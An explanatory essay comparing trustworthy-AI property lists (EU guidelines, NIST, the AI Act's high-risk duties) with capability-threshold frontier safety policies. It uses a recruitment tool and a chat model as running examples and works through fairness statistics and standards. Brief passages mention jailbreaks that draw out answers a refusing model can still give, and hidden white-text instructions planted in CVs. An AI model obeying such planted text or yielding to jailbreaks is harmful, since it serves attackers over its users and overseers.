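# Capability Thresholds and Trustworthy AI Property Lists: Two Approaches to Governing Advanced AI

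## Two ways of writing rules for AI

Governments, standards bodies and companies have written rules for AI in two main ways. Property lists, also called trustworthy AI frameworks, name qualities that every AI system should have, such as fairness, transparency, robustness and human oversight. Other documents name dangerous abilities that a very advanced model might acquire and the protections its developer must have ready by then. The companies that build the most capable models publish documents of this second kind about their own work, called frontier safety policies.

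A property list sets rules of the form "every system must have property P". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), for instance, set out seven requirements that AI systems should meet to count as trustworthy. The same requirements apply to a spam filter and a medical scanner, and a more powerful system does not face extra ones. In practice, authors soften this approach considerably. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of its own, but concedes in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) that all seven rarely apply in every setting and that organisations usually have to trade some of them against others.

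A frontier safety policy makes promises of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place". Such a promise is called an if-then commitment, and the level of dangerous ability that triggers it is called a capability threshold. Developers began publishing these policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, by working through one commitment from start to finish.

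He begins with the ability that should trigger action, which in his example is advising a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model, and should probably pause development once the warning signs appear. These requirements don't apply to models without the ability. Much of the approach's appeal comes from this condition, because people who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what should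 happen if it arrives.

In both forms, "must" can mean either a company's promise about its own conduct or a legal duty that a regulator enforces, and the rule is written the same way in either case.

### One model with two uses

A company might train a single large model and sell access to it. A software firm could then build the model into a recruitment tool that scores job applicants on their CVs and written answers and gives recruiters a ranked shortlist. The same model might also run a public chat page, where anyone could open an account and ask for help growing and spreading a pathogen.

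Both halves of this example are plausible. The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of its guidance on high-risk uses, describes a ranking tool much like the imagined one. Recruiters can overrule the tool, but its scores are the main input to their decision, and it could push down or exclude women or candidates with disabilities, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

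The double use is possible because this is a general-purpose AI model. The definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act depends on two features: the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. Unlike a chess program, which has neither feature, a model that drafts letters, writes code, summarises contracts and scores CVs has both.

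A system is the product people use, and it combines one or more models with an interface, filters and whatever else it needs. The example has one model and two systems, the recruitment tool and the chat page. Property lists mostly cover systems and frontier safety policies mostly cover models, so different organizations are able to answer their questions. The recruitment firm can examine its own shortlists but probably employs nobody who could test the model for knowledge of virology. The developer can hire virologists to run that test but may never see the applicants' CVs.

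### Abilities, tendencies and what is left over

In these documents, a property is a feature of how a system performs or how people run it. Fairness in the recruitment tool could mean that equally qualified men and women receive similar scores, but this is one of several possible readings, and NIST warns that standards of fairness differ between cultures and applications. Accountability is mostly a property of the organisation, and means that a rejected applicant can find someone who has to answer for the decision.

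A capability is something a model can do at a given level of skill and under given conditions. If the imagined model can talk a beginner through a failed attempt to grow a virus, it has that capability, even if nobody has ever asked it to. A model that fails when someone types a bare question may succeed with a search tool, more computing time or further training. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. Because libraries and search engines already give a would-be attacker some help, testers also need to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at the harmful task with the model than with existing resources.

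Propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. A locksmith is able to open a neighbour's front door but ordinarily has no tendency to. If the recruitment tool gives lower scores to people whose CVs show a long gap for childcare, that is a propensity, because the tool does it without being coaxed and it isn't a skill. Refusing to answer questions about pathogens is also a propensity. The distinction matters in this case because a model that refuses may still be able to answer, and someone who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") may get the answer.

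A safeguard is a measure that reduces the probability or severity of a harm. On the chat page, it might be a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, an identity check on new accounts, or tight security around the weights. In the recruitment tool, it might be a person who rereads a sample of the rejected applications. None of these works every time. The filter can miss an oddly phrased question, and a tired reviewer can overlook a bad score. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk.

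Risk tolerance is the level of residual risk that an organisation or a regulator has decided in advance to accept. An employer might decide to accept a small difference between the average scores of men and women, write down a figure, and stop using the tool if the difference exceeds it. NIST leaves that figure to each organisation. Setting one for the chat page is much less comfortable, because the developer would have to write down what chance of helping to cause an epidemic it is prepared to accept. Most developers do not. Bengio and colleagues observe that frontier safety policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power, and that companies often set their tolerance only implicitly, through what they do, which means that it is sometimes not decided in advance.

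### What each kind of check finds, and what it leaves alone

An auditor who brings a property list to this company will test the recruitment tool on a large set of applications. The auditor will check whether equally qualified people get similar scores regardless of sex, age or disability, whether applicants know that software has scored them, whether anyone can explain a low score to them, and whether a recruiter can overrule it. NIST advises measuring accuracy on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, so the applications should resemble those that employers receive. The results will be rates and averages over many ordinary cases.

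Nothing in that work gives the auditor a reason to ask about the most dangerous thing the model could help a stranger do. The lists come closest with words like "safe" and "secure", and NIST extends resilience to cover abuse and misuse of a model. But these terms don't specify a level of ability at which the duties change. An auditor could thoroughly assess the safety and security of the shortlists without ever asking the model about anthrax.

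A tester who works from a frontier safety policy does not use the shortlists. She brings in biologists and tries as hard as she can to get the model to give a beginner real help with a weapon. If the model falls short by a comfortable margin, the threshold for biological weapons triggers no further requirements. If it can give that help, or if she cannot rule it out, she checks whether the filters would hold against a determined person and whether a thief could reach the weights. A high average refusal rate does little to reassure her, because one working route to the dangerous advice matters more than a thousand refusals.

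She also never needs to look at a CV. The model could put every applicant over fifty at the bottom of the list and still be well under the threshold.

The two findings are independent, and so are their remedies. The imagined model might be fair but dangerous, biased but harmless, or both biased and dangerous. Retraining it on a better balanced set of applications would not change how it answers the pathogen question, and filtering pathogen questions would not change how it ranks the applications. A company that reports success on one problem has given no information about the other, even though both concern the same model and may both be called "safety."

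### Form and subject

Only part of this contrast comes from the form of the rules. A conditional rule could require an employer to stop using a hiring tool if its scores for men and women differ by more than a set amount. The trigger would be a propensity rather than a capability, but the rule would work the same way. An unconditional rule could also cover weapons, by forbidding any AI system to give advice on building them. A few developers have mixed the two approaches. Among the frontier safety policies that Bengio and colleagues survey, the one from the chip maker Nvidia covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the one from Cohere, a developer of language models, covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

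These are exceptions, though. In practice, property lists deal with ordinary performance across many uses, and frontier safety policies deal with rare, very severe outcomes. The same division now appears in the research literature. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and copyright alongside weapons and loss of control. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and presented their work as a complement to assessments of rights, fairness and privacy.

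The difference in subject affects what can count as evidence. A system that scores job applicants unfairly may do so every working day. Each case is small compared with an epidemic, though serious for the applicant, and investigators can collect cases, count them and check whether a correction has worked. Catastrophic weapons provide no such series of cases, and the risk has to be assessed before any attack occurs. Testers must infer what a stranger might do with a model from what it can do in a controlled setting, and every step of that inference is open to dispute.

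Two complaints about these rules need separate answers. The complaint that frontier policies ignore discrimination is about the subjects companies have chosen, so a company could meet it by adding a line to its policy, whether or not that line was any good. The complaint that property lists make no allowance for how powerful a model is concerns the form of the rules, so adding more properties would not help.

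The two approaches can be compared on three questions. The first is which harms each kind of rule can describe. A property list needs a quality that people can name and recognise in very different systems. A capability threshold needs an ability that someone can describe before any model has it, and a believable path from that ability to serious harm. Some harms easily fit one of these descriptions, some fit both, and some may fit neither.

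Checking that the recruitment tool treats people fairly is a different kind of task from checking that the model cannot help with a weapon, and the two can go wrong in different ways. It also matters a lot whether the person checking works for the developer.

The last question is whether one framework can hold both kinds of rule. The most developed attempt is the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. It is easy to put both sets of rules in one document, but harder to say whether a single standard of acceptable risk can cover both a skewed shortlist and a small chance of an epidemic, or who should set priorities when money and testers are short. The two kinds of rule can also conflict. An outside researcher looking for bias in the recruitment tool would learn most from free access to the model's weights, but the developer has to lock those weights away if the model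 can help someone build a weapon.

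## 2018–2020: Lists of properties a trustworthy system should have

Many property lists already existed when the European Union began to write its own. A project called AI4People had tried to merge them by grouping nine principles from an EU advisory group on ethics and 36 from other documents under four headings: do good, do no harm, respect people's choices, and be just. Medical ethicists had used the same four since the 1970s. The project added a fifth, explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

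In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which would write guidelines for AI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, adopted all five of the project's principles and listed ten requirements. After a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the group dropped "do good" as a separate principle, leaving four, and cut the requirements to seven. The Commission published the final text on 8 April 2019.

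### From rights to a checklist

According to the group, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. It follows the laws that apply to it and respects moral principles and values. It is robust both technically and in its social setting, because a system built with good intentions can still hurt someone when it fails. The guidelines leave lawfulness to existing law and deal with the other two components.

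The group started with the fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and Charter, such as dignity, freedom and equality, and derived four principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It then used the principles to derive the seven requirements, and the requirements to write a list of questions for developers. The draft gives an example of this reasoning. Every person has dignity, so people should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To choose freely, they need enough information to decide whether to use an AI system, so developers should obtain informed consent.

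The table lists the seven requirements, the main principle behind each in the final text, and what each asks in the European Commission's summary.

| Requirement | Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Respect for human autonomy | People can make informed decisions, and someone oversees the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Prevention of harm | The system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong |
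| Privacy and data governance | Prevention of harm | Developers protect personal data, check its quality and control access to it |
| Transparency | Explicability | People know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation that suits them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects |
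| Societal and environmental well-being | Fairness and prevention of harm | Developers consider society, other living beings and future generations |
| Accountability | Fairness | Someone answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can get redress |

These steps are looser than a logical derivation, not least because a word like "fairness" has several possible readings.

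From June to December 2019, organisations tried out a first version of the questions in the bottom layer and commented on it through a survey, interviews and an online forum. The group published the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in July 2020 as a PDF and a prototype web tool. A firm uses the list to assess its own system and does not have to show the answers to anyone outside the firm. The questions include whether the firm has procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and whether it has a stop button or some other way to abort an operation safely.

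In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a similar list of five principles: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies soon adopted them. In *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, Gasparotti (2019) compared the principles with the EU's guidelines and found no major difference, although he thought the EU's were clearer and more detailed.

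### What a list can express

The lists work best when a system harms an identifiable person. If the recruitment tool rejects a qualified applicant because of her disability, and she can get neither a reason nor a hearing, the requirements of fairness, transparency and accountability each cover part of what went wrong. In the draft, the group suggested that money may be enough redress for someone whose medical claim a system wrongly refuses, while a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money.

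A ranking of severity is much harder to find in the draft. The group listed its ten requirements alphabetically to stress that all were equally important. Its members knew that a bad song recommendation matters less than a bad recommendation about critical medical treatment, and they called for a tailored approach, but they let whoever applied the list decide how to tailor it. The closest they came to a scale was a rule that a system with more autonomy needs more testing and stricter governance. This rule is conditional, like a capability threshold, but it sets no level at which any particular protection becomes compulsory. It also depends on autonomy, which is how much people let a system do alone and may be far less than the system is able to do.

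The requirements can also conflict. To find out whether the recruitment tool marks down disabled applicants, the firm has to know which applicants are disabled, but respect for privacy is a reason not to collect that information. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recognised this tension between correcting bias and protecting privacy, and also warned that transparency can enable misuse. It advised organisations to document and communicate their trade-offs but offered no rule for making them, and conceded in the draft that there was "no set way" to deal with conflicts between principles.

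Under the final guidelines, if nobody can identify an ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not go ahead in that form. But the guidelines contain no test of what is acceptable and leave the judgement to the organisation that wants to use the system. Similarly, a firm can confirm under ALTAI that it has a stop button without deciding in advance when to press it.

### The red lines and the long-term risks

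Some members of the group wanted to rule out certain uses of AI. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, reconstructed the dispute from interviews with members. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

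A version of the list appeared in an early draft, which leaked. According to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, by the law firm Freshfields, that draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", with uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In its published December draft, the group renamed the section "Critical concerns raised by AI". The section still covered Metzinger and Bergmann's four subjects, but the group added that its members had not agreed on how far these were concerns, and asked the public for its views.

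The group then weakened its wording on scoring further. In another part of the December draft, it had written that governments should never systematically score citizens. The final text omits that sentence and allows scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair.

Members who spoke to Klöver and Fanta blamed industry. By the journalists' count, 26 of the 52 experts came from companies or their lobby associations, four were specialists in ethics, and ten represented consumer protection and civil rights organisations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said the term "red lines" was removed at the insistence of the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association for technology companies, who declined to comment. The successive drafts confirm that the red lines were removed, but the account of who removed them comes from people who had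 argued against removing them.

Metzinger told the journalists that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles. This is a slight overstatement, because the final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. Still, a company that scores citizens could claim to respect dignity much more easily than it could claim to obey a ban on scoring them.

The group also disagreed about long-term risks. A subsection of the December draft covered possibilities it acknowledged were speculative, including conscious AI, machines that make their own moral judgements, and an artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. The draft warned that such a system might lose its alignment with human values, however carefully its designers had built them in, because nobody could be sure that its goals would survive repeated redesign. It argued that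 the risk justified spending resources on reducing the uncertainty because the harm might be very high, even if the probability was very low.

Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in, so industry does not appear to have led the opposition this time. The final text keeps a short paragraph with a call for regular assessments of long-term concerns, although the journalists write that only a footnote remained of the section. The examples moved to that footnote, next to a remark that many people consider them unrealistic.

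Companies later used much the same reasoning about unlikely but very severe harms when they wrote capability thresholds, and critics came to treat its near-absence from the lists as a serious fault. But even the longer version would not have worked as a threshold, because it did not describe an ability that a tester could look for or specify what a developer should do if it were found.

### Are principles enough?

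In slides for a panel at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) wrote that industry strongly dominated the guidelines and that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. In an op-ed the next month, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject. In the extract reprinted as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he also dismissed the title's phrase "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, on the grounds that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

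His main charge was "ethics washing", meaning that companies keep a debate about ethics going to postpone or prevent binding law. The group was also supposed to advise the Commission on regulation, but Klöver and Fanta report that it interrupted that work in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. This shows that the guidelines delayed the discussion of law for some months, but not that anyone planned the delay.

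Others viewed the guidelines more favourably. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders overall welcomed how practical the guidelines were, and even Klöver and Fanta found them "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. These assessments can be reconciled with Metzinger's view, because the guidelines were concrete about what a careful organisation should consider and document but much vaguer about what it must not do.

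Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, made a more general argument in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He noted that AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, but argued that medicine has four things AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of patient health and a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas the developer of a recruitment tool works for employers, whose interests may differ from the applicants'. Medicine also has a long professional history in which doctors have worked out what good conduct means. It has proven methods for turning principles into everyday practice, such as review by ethics committees. Finally, doctors who break the rules can lose their licences, while a software developer who ignores a principle of fairness usually risks nothing comparable.

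Mittelstadt also distrusted the broad agreement on principles. One employer may think a hiring shortlist is fair if equally qualified people get equal scores, and another may think it should contain as many women as men. Both can endorse fairness, but they will disagree again when someone has to build a tool to produce the shortlist. On this view, the ease with which the EU and the OECD arrived at similar lists is weak evidence that they had settled anything.

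ALTAI partly addresses his complaint about methods by turning principles into questions a developer can answer. But developers assess their own answers and face no penalty for bad ones, so it doesn't address his complaint about accountability.

The usual reply is that principles were a first step towards law. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had said in its draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and should not deter it. FERMA, a European association of risk managers, told its members in 2019 that the guidelines were not binding but could shape future EU legislation. Many critics also wanted legislation. Molavi (2019), for instance, called for effective red lines and described a focus on law enforcement as the essential next step.

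Later events mostly support the reply, at least in the EU. In June 2019, two months after the guidelines came out, the same expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses, although two of the group's ethicists complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The EU AI Act eventually turned several of the seven requirements into duties for high-risk systems and banned some forms of social scoring. Mittelstadt's argument still applies in full to companies that publish their own lists of principles, because they have no legislature to turn those principles into law.

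## 2020–2024: From listed properties to tests and legal duties

Between 2020 and 2024, officials in the United States and Europe tried to turn words like "fairness" into things people could check. Even if the law requires fairness, an inspector who visits the recruitment firm has to know what to look for. NIST published a voluntary method in January 2023. The EU went further with the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), which imposes fines for breaching duties based on several of the expert group's seven requirements.

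### From a word to a test

Suppose the recruitment firm wants to check one property of its tool, fairness to men and women. The firm needs a metric, a quantity it can calculate, such as the difference between the share of men and the share of women who reach the shortlist. It also needs a test population, the set of applicants whose CVs it will run through the tool.

The firm next needs an acceptance level, the largest difference it will tolerate. It should write this figure down before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick a limit that the tool meets. Finally, the firm needs an evidence file that records these choices, the results and the version of the tool, so that someone else can repeat the test or dispute it.

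Measuring fairness as a difference between two percentages leaves out much of the original idea. Fairness to applicants might include a reason for a rejection and a chance to appeal, and the measure covers neither. But the firm now has a claim that can be tested and could turn out to be false, which it didn't have when it only promised to be fair.

### 30% and 27%

Suppose the firm sets its limit at 5 percentage points and tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The tool shortlists 300 men (30%) and 270 women (27%), so it appears to pass with a gap of 3 points.

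However, the firm wants to know how the tool will treat future applicants, and a different 2,000 people would have produced a somewhat different gap by chance. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, it would contain the true gap about 95 times in 100. For the difference between two rates, the standard approximation is:

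gap ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shortlisting rates for men and women, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of each. The square root is about 0.02, so the margin is about 4 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 7 points. A negative gap means the tool favours women. The true gap could be zero or almost 7 points, so the firm has not shown that it is under 5 points.

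The firm could truthfully report that it "found no significant difference", because the interval includes zero. That would be misleading, since a small enough test will usually miss even a large difference. To show that the gap is within the limit, the top of the interval must be below 5 points, which requires more applicants.

With 10,000 people in each group and the same two rates, the margin shrinks to about 1.25 points and the interval runs from about 1.75 to 4.25. The firm has now shown that the gap is under 5 points. It has also shown that the gap is probably real, because the interval no longer includes zero. The tool favours men slightly, and it passes. (About 3,900 people per group would have been just enough.)

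Small groups are much harder to test. If the firm can find only 100 applicants with a particular disability and compares them with 100 other applicants, and the two rates stay the same, the interval runs from about −9.5 to 15.5 points. The firm learns almost nothing from this about whether it meets its limit. People in small groups are often the ones a fairness rule is meant to protect.

A bigger sample also wouldn't settle which metric the firm should use. Suppose 500 of the first 1,000 men and 450 of the first 1,000 women were qualified for the job, and the tool shortlisted 60% of the qualified people in each group and nobody else. The shortlist would contain 300 men and 270 women. An employer who thinks fairness means equal treatment of equally qualified people would see no gap. But if 500 people in each group were qualified, the same shortlist would contain 60% of the qualified men and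 54% of the qualified women, and the 6-point gap would fail the test. The result depends on how someone defines fairness and on who decides which applicants are qualified.

Someone also had to choose the 5-point limit. A 3-point gap may seem small when the rates are 30% and 27%, but if they were 4% and 1%, the same gap would mean that women were only a quarter as likely as men to reach the shortlist.

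Even a clear pass applies only to the use and population the firm tested. A result for graduates applying for office jobs in Dublin is weak evidence about experienced welders in Gdańsk, whose CVs and prospective employers' requirements are different. If the developer updates the underlying model, the firm needs to run the test again.

### NIST's method

The first half of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* is a property list with seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, which means that it does its job correctly and consistently. It is also safe, fair (with harmful bias under control), protective of privacy, and secure and resilient against attacks and failures. People can explain and interpret its results, and its makers are accountable for it and open about how it works. The EU's expert group had treated its requirements as equally important, but NIST made validity and reliability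 the base for the rest. If the recruitment tool's scores have nothing to do with how well people do the job, the tool isn't trustworthy, however well it protects their data. NIST also sets accountability and transparency apart, because they relate to all the other characteristics.

The second half describes what an organisation should do about these characteristics, under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. To map its risks, the recruitment firm works out who will use the scores, whom they will affect and what could go wrong. To measure them, it chooses metrics and runs tests like the one above. To manage them, it decides which risks to deal with first and what to do, which might mean withdrawing the tool. Governing covers the policies and lines of responsibility that make people do this work. It applies at every stage of risk management, while an organisation can carry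 out the other three for a single system.

arc42's *NIST AI RMF* describes this as a process rather than a set of fixed controls. A firm that follows it must think about an acceptance level, but the framework doesn't provide one. It also doesn't settle what to do when two characteristics conflict. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) quotes NIST's warning that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. A firm with only 100 disabled applicants could easily face this problem, and it would have to decide for itself how much accuracy to give up. It could also ignore the framework, because NIST can't make anyone use it.

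### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act makes similar work compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of what people use it for. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the eight areas of use in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The recruitment tool is high-risk because it is used in employment.

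Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for these systems. The provider, in this example the software firm that develops and sells the recruitment tool, is mainly responsible for meeting them. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The table summarises the current text of the EU AI Act.

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before it goes on the market |
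| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct biases |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Write a file that demonstrates compliance, and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations |
| 14 | Human oversight | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system |
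| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and protect the system against errors and attacks |

Much of this, including the stop button, was already in the expert group's checklist, but the Act also covers every step of a test. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. Article 10 requires test data that suit the people and setting the system is intended for, so data on graduates in Dublin would not be enough for a tool sold to shipyards in Gdańsk. Article 11 requires the evidence file. Where appropriate, the provider must also tell employers how the tool performs for specific groups of people.

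The Act also calls for an acceptance level but does not set a figure. Article 9 requires measures such that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides. In practice the provider decides first, although an authority may later disagree. A firm could plausibly defend a limit of 5 points, 2 points, or a limit on a different metric. A tool that satisfies Article 9 could still break anti-discrimination laws, which apply separately.

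The EU did settle one conflict that its expert group had left open, between correcting bias and protecting privacy. Article 4a, added to the Act in 2026 to replace an earlier provision, lets a provider use sensitive information, such as which applicants are disabled, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be adequate. The provider must protect the information, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The article gives providers a rule they can apply to this trade-off, which the general advice to document trade-offs did not.

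Nearly all of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the tool in white text on a CV, but it would have little reason to ask whether the model behind the tool could help someone grow a virus. The public chat page is generally outside these articles unless its provider offers it for one of the high-risk uses. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models approach the virus risk differently.

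### Who checks the provider

Before selling the tool, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For a recruitment tool, Annex VI of the Act sets out a three-part internal check. The firm verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's standards, examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool complies, and checks that its design process and plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts a CE mark on the product.

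No outsider takes part in this. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently come under the rules for outside assessment bodies, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. Products such as medical devices may need an outside assessment under their own sector's laws.

The procedure closely resembles the expert group's checklist, since in both a firm answers questions about its own work. But the firm must now keep a file that the authorities can inspect, and it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. This partly addresses Mittelstadt's complaint that AI developers face no penalty for ignoring principles, though how much will depend on whether national authorities have the staff to inspect the files.

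### The missing standards

The EU planned to spell out what "sufficiently representative" means through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished draft and, if it reflects the law accurately, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it has met the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Firms may ignore the standards, but then they have to show for themselves that they meet every requirement.

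The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them from two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the development of standards. National members normally comment on a draft in an enquiry and then hold a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the new procedure allows them to skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, and comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and that several members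 of the technical committee warned that these measures could undermine consensus.

Their concern has some merit, because these committees are deciding details that legislators left open. Outsiders have also complained that they can't easily see how the work is done or who does it. One complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for the two organisations and the range of experts on the committee, according to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed that November.

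The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that firms that implement it get a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Much like ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, Article 17 is about how a provider runs its organisation. A firm could have excellent procedures and still sell a tool with a 10-point gap. Firms cannot yet rely on a harmonised standard to claim compliance with any of Articles 9 to 15.

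Further draft standards, on risk management and logging, went out for enquiry in May 2026, and another draft deals with bias. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the bias standard includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If this wording survives, the standard will help the recruitment firm measure and reduce unwanted bias, but the firm will still have to specify which bias is unwanted. The finished standard seems unlikely to contain anything like a 5-point limit.

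The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for regulated products. In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, citing the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

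At the end of 2026, Articles 9 to 15 are law but do not yet bind anyone, and there is no enforcement record to judge them by. Some tools may remain exempt for much longer. If the recruitment firm lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool to private employers without meeting these requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

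### Acceptable to whom?

If the firm eventually meets all of these requirements, its tool will legally count as trustworthy. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that the EU equated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks, which they argue is a different thing. They first published this objection in 2022, while the Act was still a proposal. Mittelstadt had previously argued that principles alone could not guarantee ethical AI.

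The EU has an economic reason for caring about trust. It hopes that if the law controls the risks of AI, people will trust the technology and buy more of it, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023). Laux and colleagues reviewed earlier research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that this view of trust is simplistic and that the EU is overselling what its regulation can do. In the abstract of the 2022 version of their paper, they warned that people's trust in AI may not match how trustworthy it is.

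The mismatch can go in either direction. One applicant might distrust a tool that has passed every test, because she distrusts the employer using it. Another might trust a bad tool because it has a CE mark. Better risk management would improve the tool but might not change either person's mind.

As a prediction about public attitudes, this is plausible but untested, since the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The research behind it is also mostly about public services, and people may trust a private recruiter for different reasons. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (Ho and Caals, 2024) gives the Act more credit, interpreting it as an attempt to create the conditions in which people can form trust in AI used in health care. If the Act makes recruitment tools less biased, applicants will benefit whether or not they trust the tools more. The EU could answer part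 of the objection by promising acceptable risk and leaving out the word "trustworthy".

But someone still has to decide what is acceptable. In the larger test, the tool shortlisted 3,000 men and 2,700 women, and the firm accepted this result because it met a limit the firm had chosen itself. The women who missed out had no say in that limit. The expert group's guidelines had asked developers to involve the people their systems affect, but Articles 9 to 15 do not require this.

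## 2023–2024: Policies triggered by dangerous capabilities

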